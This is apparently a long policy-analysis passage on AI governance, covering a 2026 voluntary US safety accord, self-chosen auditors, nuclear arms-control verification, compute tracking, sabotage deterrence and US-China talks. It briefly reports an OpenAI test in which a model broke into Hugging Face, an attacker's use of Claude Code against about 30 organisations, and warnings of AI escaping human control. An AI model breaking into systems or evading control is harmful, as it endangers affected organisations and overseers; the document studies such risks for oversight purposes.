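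1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

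The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. It cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

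The accord had no timetable until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies then agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

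Lehman had a version of every layer of oversight: risk limits, a risk department, an outside auditor, Ernst & Young, and a board committee for finance and risk. The auditor approved the 2007 accounts, which did not reveal that Lehman had used an accounting device to take about $39 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the year. Ernst & Young maintained that the accounts followed the rules. The board committee met twice in 2006 and twice in 2007.

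The accord is also weaker than the programme that Cox abandoned, because the SEC had its own staff examining the banks and at least a formula for capital. The accord's best feature may be the regular meetings at which companies are to agree on safety standards. Congress could then write those standards into law, a possibility the accord mentions.

### Auditors that developers choose

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as banks hired their own rating agencies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could agree to examine only a few minor risks, write a favourable report and leave customers thinking that the whole system was safe. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter qualifications, but the accord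 does lack these rules.

Weil makes the comparison with rating agencies explicitly. He also considers a counterexample, Underwriters Laboratories, whose product tests are trustworthy even though manufacturers now pay for them. He thinks this works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could injure, so they insist on honest tests. Frontier AI, however, can harm people who never bought it. The crisis suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because investors who bought bad mortgage securities lost their own or their clients' money and still did not get honest ratings. Buyers also have to be able to discover that a certificate is wrong, which happens much sooner with a faulty toaster than with a faulty mortgage pool.

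AIG is a warning about Weil's alternative, compulsory insurance. It had sold protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities but set aside very little to pay claims, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it. Weil does say that insurers need enough capital to cover what they promise, but his proposal depends heavily on regulators enforcing that requirement.

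Ball's private oversight bodies face the same difficulty, although he designed safeguards against it. A government commission would license several of them, and each would set safety and security standards and audit its developers every year. In return, developers would get a shield from liability for harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate every victim of phone fraud.

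The shield does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent companies, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could still face lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's own test. Ball would also let legislators restrict the shield to smaller harms, for example those below $500 million. To keep the oversight bodies independent, he suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from their boards and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

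His main defence against a race to the bottom is collective punishment. If the commission finds an oversight body negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its shield. A careful developer therefore has reason to avoid a lax body whose other clients might cause a disaster.

Suppose a lax body would save a developer $200 million a year in safety costs, and there is a 5% chance each year that another client's disaster will end the body's licence. The developer will still choose the lax body unless losing the shield would cost it more than $4 billion. If the developer could quickly get a new shield from another body, the loss would probably be much smaller.

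The commission would also have to be willing to use its power. Revoking the licence of a body that certified most of the industry would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the most popular body would be the hardest to punish. For years, the SEC has had the power to revoke credit-rating agencies' registrations, but it has never expelled any of the big three. Its toughest step against Standard & Poor's was a one-year suspension in 2015 from rating one type of commercial mortgage security. Weil adds that the commission would need much technical expertise to judge the oversight bodies' work, and the lack of that expertise was the reason for using private bodies.

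Several American legislatures have taken up the idea anyway. California's SB 813, which would have offered a liability shield, failed in 2026. Connecticut created a pilot program with up to five licensed bodies, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. But Weil expects developers to choose and pay their own auditors under all of these plans.

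A simpler remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own inspectors. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose the agencies that rate their securities.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran in Gujarat, India, with factories that had to hire environmental auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the rechecks, and pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But the six companies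 that signed the accord could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for Congress, by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign their auditors.

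## Nuclear arms control as a precedent for restraining an AI race

The US government had legal power over every American bank before 2008, but the United States and the Soviet Union had no government above them, and each feared the other might try to destroy it. They still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governance optimists can therefore argue that hostile states restrained a very dangerous arms race without a common ruler and could do the same with AI.

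### From the Baruch Plan to SALT

The first attempt at nuclear arms control failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

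The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to restrict nuclear testing until 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They had hoped to ban every test, but instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a total ban would have required inspections of suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The treaty left out underground tests, and the two countries later carried out more than 1,000 of them.

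In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Nine countries have them today.

Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals took longest. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks in January 1967, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first agreements in May 1972, nearly 23 years after the first Soviet test. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads in 1972 and about 70,300 at the peak in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

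### Cuts, and the end of New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning those ready for use.

The world has an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. That is 83% below the peak, but treaties were not the only cause of the decline. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for keeping them.

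New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the main limits during negotiations, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

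If that deal existed, it achieved little. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington was refusing a dialogue under current conditions. In September the Kremlin said talks should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association notes that formal talks among the nuclear powers have gone on since 2010 without tangible results. An analyst told Cole (2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*) that China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations.

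A study of 128 arms control agreements suggests that strict verification was mostly limited to one period. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40% of all the agreements had no oversight. Optimists who cite arms control as a precedent are relying mostly on what was achieved in a few unusual years.

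### How inspectors caught cheating

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared three kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | What the parties tracked | Who checked | What could expose cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Uranium and plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Intelligence tips, then swabs for nuclear particles |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits | Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Each side checked the other | Satellites, radar and, from 1987, inspections |
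| Test bans | Nuclear explosions | National agencies, later also a network of about 300 stations | Seismic waves and airborne particles |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count, weigh and seal it. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards. Countries that cheated built secret sites instead. Iraq ran a weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited, and other countries learned how advanced it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated wider powers for the IAEA, which later found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran.

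SALT relied on satellites, because the Soviet Union regarded inspections as spying. The INF Treaty went much further by having each country send about 30 monitors to live beside a missile factory in the other. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they emitted. In New START inspections, soft covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design.

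The strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, whereas weaker predecessors failed several times. Baker concludes that governments should build a limited verification system for AI early and leave room to strengthen it. But the record of the strongest systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because he found very few serious attempts to cheat them. The clearest attempt was Russia's development of a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of this 26 years after the treaty took effect and eventually withdrew from it.

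### Counting chips and data centres

AI chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

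Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre depends on its size. The table measures size in Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and the last two columns assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its top speed:

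| Chips | Power | Outward signs | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, visible to satellites | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like a hotel's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

Published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden data centre with 1,000 chips could exceed the strictest limit in a month but would hardly matter under the loosest. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computation, so an agreement would have to adopt stricter limits over time, and these are the hardest to enforce. If a government deliberately hid a data centre, inspectors could not rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

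Inspectors would also need to know where declared chips are and how they are used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and describes a less intrusive way to check location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking use by monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. This monitoring would provide evidence about declared machines but could not reveal undeclared ones, a weakness the IAEA also had in Iraq.

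Better monitoring may even make an agreement harder to reach. Daley explains that records of chip use and outages could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and that AI will get better at inferring this. A government that fears revealing this will offer less access. Its rivals will then be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement will demand more intrusive inspections. The 1963 dispute over whether to have three or seven inspections had the same cause.

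### Algorithms leave fewer traces

Researchers can improve AI without a large data centre. Developers produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small in the world. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the most capable models would still need more chips at some point.

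Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence, lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on research. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, and AI systems that check code for forbidden experiments without showing it to foreign inspectors. Many of these depend on watching people, which is easier now because perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers matter. It will get harder as AI takes over more of the research, because a program is easier to copy and hide than a scientist.

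A treaty that limits only what inspectors can see can shift competition to whatever it leaves unlimited. SALT negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them, and the superpowers competed on warheads instead. A treaty that limited only computing power would push developers towards better algorithms in the same way.

### How much was luck?

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other accounts differ on how close he came to firing.

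On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him.

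No treaty prevented war on either day. Arms control may still have made such moments rarer, for example by removing missiles that could reach their targets within minutes. But the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence of good management. If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance of 80 peaceful years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times, or 45%:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
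|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3% | 9% | 95% |

Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, which is a small shift given how different the two futures are. The record does count against a risk as high as 3%. The true risk also varied from year to year, and nobody can measure how much treaties lowered it, because there is no Cold War without treaties to compare.

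This weakens the precedent considerably. Historians can show that rivals signed agreements and mostly kept them, but not that the agreements made the world safe enough. An AI agreement could have an equally good record for decades and still leave a risk that no government should accept.

### Parity and dominance

Nuclear rivals could accept parity because, once each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a lead of a few hundred warheads changed little. Fujimoto and Benz describe arms control as a product of that situation. In the 1940s and 1950s, when the United States was far ahead, it tried to keep its lead.

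A lead in AI might be worth much more than a lead in nuclear weapons if it allowed one country to improve its systems faster and faster and dominate the others permanently, and this would make cheating on an agreement more tempting. Suppose a government values an agreement that keeps it level with its rival at 50 points. If inspectors catch it cheating, the race resumes and it gets 20. For a nuclear power with thousands of warheads, a few hundred secret ones might raise the score to only 52, so cheating has a lower expected score than complying as long as inspectors have more than a 6.25% chance of catching it. If cheating successfully on an AI agreement brought lasting dominance worth 100, inspectors would need more than a 62.5% chance, which is ten times as high.

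The leading country would also have less reason to sign. Daley thinks monitoring is plausible mainly if neither side can be sure that a lead will last. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, which gives some support to such doubts.

The winner might also fail to control the system it built. If a government thought there was an even chance of this and valued that outcome at zero, winning would be worth only 50 on average, no more than keeping the agreement. This is the best reply to the dominance argument, because it would make a race to superintelligence resemble a nuclear war that nobody can win. But it depends on leaders believing in the danger. Cold War leaders already had the example of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis did much to persuade them of the danger of nuclear war.

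### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, attack power supplies or data centres. The threat needs no treaty, and it is supposed to make dominance unattainable, so that even the leader has a reason to negotiate.

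MAIM lacks the clear signal that nuclear deterrence had. A government knows when a nuclear bomb has exploded, but nobody can say exactly when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance, so a rival might attack too early or too late. A country expecting sabotage would also have reason to scatter or bury its data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. And bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

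Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by secretly expanding its weapons programme. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. Destroying an AI data centre would leave the researchers and their algorithms intact, so the project could resume wherever enough chips survived.

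### Is AI something a treaty can count?

Some critics reject the whole comparison because AI is not a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz summarise three differences identified by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital rather than physical, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. A treaty could cover private companies, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers private nuclear power stations. The other two differences are harder to overcome. Unlike warheads, chips can be switched within hours from running a hospital's software to training a cyberweapon.

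Baker answers that uranium also has both peaceful and military uses, and inspectors deal with this by tracking the material. Biological weapons are a less encouraging comparison, and probably a closer one for software. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989.

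Daley therefore examines a more modest agreement for AI. Each side would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to limit them. This would reduce the danger of surprise without requiring either side to accept parity. It would not cover improvements that need no large training run, such as giving an existing model more time to reason. Monitors would also have to detect an undeclared run before it finished, because the developer could then copy the model.

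## Rival states without a common regulator

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without waiting for a treaty. But its rules don't apply abroad, so a foreign company can keep cutting corners and may take customers from careful companies.

### When one country regulates alone

In the earlier two-firm game, an expected penalty of 5 for hurrying made both firms careful, because one regulator could fine them both. Now suppose the firms are in different countries and only the home country has a regulator. The home firm still does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. The foreign firm faces no penalty, so it hurries:

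| | Neither country regulates | Only the home country regulates | Both regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home firm earns | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Foreign firm earns | 6 | 14 | 10 |

Regulating alone costs the home firm 2 and gives its rival 8, and the home firm's lobbyists will surely point this out to legislators. But the rule still stops one firm from rushing, which may be worth more than the lost earnings, depending on who gets hurt when a firm rushes.

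### Where the harm falls

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that careless use of AI mainly harms the country that allows it. If a government lets hospitals rely on a bad diagnostic tool, its own citizens get the wrong diagnoses, so it has a reason to regulate regardless of what other governments do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AI accidents to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, and fear of accidents turned many people against nuclear power.

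In the game, suppose a hurried firm causes 20 of harm and a share *s* of it falls in the firm's own country. The government counts its firm's earnings and the harm at home, but ignores the harm its firm does abroad. Against a careful rival, hurrying is worth 14 − 20*s* to the country and care is worth 10, so the government prefers care if *s* is above 0.2. Against a hurried rival, hurrying is worth 6 − 20*s* and care is worth 4, so it prefers care if *s* is above 0.1. Nearly all the harm from a robotaxi or a hospital tool is local, so *s* is far above both thresholds.

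The result changes if winning is worth 40 instead of 14. Even if all the harm falls at home, hurrying against a careful rival leaves the country with 20, twice what it gets from care. Only a larger harm would make the government careful again:

| Value of winning | Home share needed if the harm is 20 | Home share needed if the harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | More than 20% | More than 4% |
| 40 | No share is enough | More than 30% |

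Narayanan and Kapoor in effect assume a modest prize, because they think countries gain from AI by adopting it gradually, one sector at a time. People who fear a race between states assume a large prize, such as lasting military dominance. Many of them also think the harm could be far greater than 100 and would fall on everyone, which should make every government careful. But they worry that leaders won't believe this, and a government that estimates the harm at 20 will race for a prize of 40, however large the true harm is.

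Nuclear power is also a less reassuring comparison than it first seems, because local harm leads to regulation only if the government notices it and has to answer for it. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had no full containment building, and officials had not told its operators about a known fault in the control rods. The Soviet Union suffered most of the damage, but its leaders did not have to face voters who lived nearby. Some of the harm was in other countries. A Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some farms until 2012.

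Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win. Writing in 2025, they saw no sign of this, because the talk of a race with China was about building models and they had not seen a matching rush to adopt AI carelessly. That is a fair defence of their view of adoption, but if there is a large prize, it would be in building models.

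### Harm that crosses borders

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this argument, along with cyberattacks on other countries, which they treat as misuse rather than accidents. These are the cases that do the least harm at home. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe one such cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 companies and government bodies, and broke into about four.

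Harm from accidents can cross borders too. Tran argues that such harm is built into AI supply chains and will become more common. One of her examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He would have had to establish which country's courts and laws applied, and he never sued. The harm was small, but none of it fell in the country where OpenAI is based, so in the game's terms *s* was zero.

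A country whose AI companies serve the whole world therefore has less reason to regulate them than the countries where their customers live. The United States is in that position. Other governments can regulate how people use American models at home, but they have little influence over how American companies develop them.

### Ozone, aviation and banking

Countries have solved similar problems without a world regulator. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The harm crossed every border, but the United States had good reason to act alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites an official estimate that controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined. Much of the benefit would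 come from preventing skin cancer. If other countries joined, the American benefit would rise to about $3.6 trillion.

The treaty also gave countries a financial reason to join, because members stopped buying CFCs from those that had not. Rich countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The treaty worked because cutting emissions cost countries little compared with the harm it prevented at home, and because anyone could check for violations by sampling the air.

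The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation but cannot ground an airline. The countries that airlines want to fly to enforce the standards by restricting access to their markets. Airlines can't escape this pressure because their planes have to land somewhere. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed other countries' regulators, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and did not regain its rating until September 2023.

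Bank regulators once faced the problem shown in the first table. In the 1980s American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that Japanese competitors with less capital would undercut them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common rule that other countries' banks might also have to meet in New York and London. By December, Japan and the other main banking countries had accepted a shared standard, which became the Basel Accord of 1988. The committee that wrote it has no legal power, but it succeeded because the United States and Britain controlled markets that every large international bank needed.

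The Basel rules did not prevent the 2008 crisis, and countries still watch one another before tightening them. In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator postponed the latest version by a year, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do.

In aviation and banking, a few powerful countries have penalised firms they could not regulate directly by restricting access to their markets. The same method could work on an AI company that sells subscriptions in America or Europe. It would have much less effect on a company that publishes its model's weights for free, because that company doesn't need access to those markets to distribute its model. There is also no equivalent of air sampling that would reveal careless AI research in a distant country.

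### How long a lead would last

How much a state loses by slowing down alone depends on how close its nearest rival is. The gap is hard to measure, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. But suppose the best Chinese models are three months behind the best American ones.

If American developers stopped work and their rivals kept up their pace, a three-month lead would last three months. If the Americans continued at half speed, the lead would last six months. A pause as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants legislators to consider would use up at least two thirds of the three-month lead.

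The lead might last longer than this, because followers learn from leaders. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models. To the extent that followers depend on copying, a pause by the leaders would slow them too.

Downloadable models also limit what a domestic rule can achieve. Suppose the United States required three months of safety tests before a company could release a new model. If a Chinese developer three months behind published its model's weights, Americans could download a model about as capable as the delayed one by the time the tests ended, and it might not have passed similar tests. The government could ban hospitals and banks from using the downloaded model, but it could not recall the copies. The tests would still prevent some harm, particularly from models much more capable than any available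 to download.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to make its lead last longer. Dodge and Hochberg want much stricter controls that would also cover software, chip-making tools, the movement of skilled workers and access to chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that America and its allies could keep control of these supplies for five to ten years. They see no point in an agreement with China, because they expect that American courts would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would ignore it.

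Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence suggests that export controls are also hard to enforce. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the part of their article containing these examples.) If China will evade any rule it can, that weakens the case for both export controls and treaties, although a smuggler has to obtain physical chips and a government breaking a treaty may not.

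Export controls can also give the leading country more time for safety work, but only if it uses the time that way. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", which would leave none of that time for safety. The controls also do nothing about the race among American companies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. At the Beijing summit in May, officials discussed best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China. He thought Beijing wanted to talk because America was in the lead.

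On 20 September Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. The Washington summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

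Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the U.S.-China AI talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Chernobyl is a better precedent for this problem than for local harm. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention requiring any country with a nuclear accident to warn others if radiation might cross its borders. But a radiation leak is fairly easy to define, and neighbours can detect it with their own instruments. An AI company might not know for weeks that one of its agents had broken into a foreign network, and its government might prefer not to admit that the company had such an agent.

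Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "joint guardrails", but China's own short account adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Bessent said that the two leaders also wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Narayanan and Kapoor left out military AI, so even a vague understanding between the two states is useful. But by the end of the month neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo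 Finance, 2026).

### China's interest in safety

Chinese sources are mixed on whether China would slow AI development if the United States did, though Americans who oppose slowing down often assume it would not. Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could escape human control drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

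In November Qing Yuan warned in an essay for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, Qing wrote, AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. Qing also argued that no country could contain such risks alone, citing AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in 2026 that investigators traced to several countries.

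jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy, and Qing doesn't propose slowing AI development. Qing wants countries to start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and blames unilateral export controls for destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessment. Starting with less sensitive subjects is sensible diplomacy, but cooperation on them would do little to restrain a race to build more capable models.

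Other Chinese writers disagree about how fast to develop AI. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who runs a government research academy, wrote in the same journal that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China. The AI researcher Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that he would rather go slightly slower and make AI safe, and called for an international body with the power to act. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

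China, like America, has both safety advocates and companies in a hurry. This matters because a government that thinks its rival will always hurry has no reason to offer a deal. Two Chinese scholars, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), argue that comparisons with the Cold War can mislead by reducing the world to two players. A deal between Washington and Beijing would still leave France's Mistral, for example, free to publish its models.

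### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

Britain hopes to bring in more countries. It will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
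2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Shared testing could help governments that can't assess frontier models themselves. But the announcement includes no penalty for countries that ignore the standards, nothing like the trade ban on CFCs or the loss of new air routes. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, notes that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Without them, the compact would mostly bind countries that don't build the most capable models.

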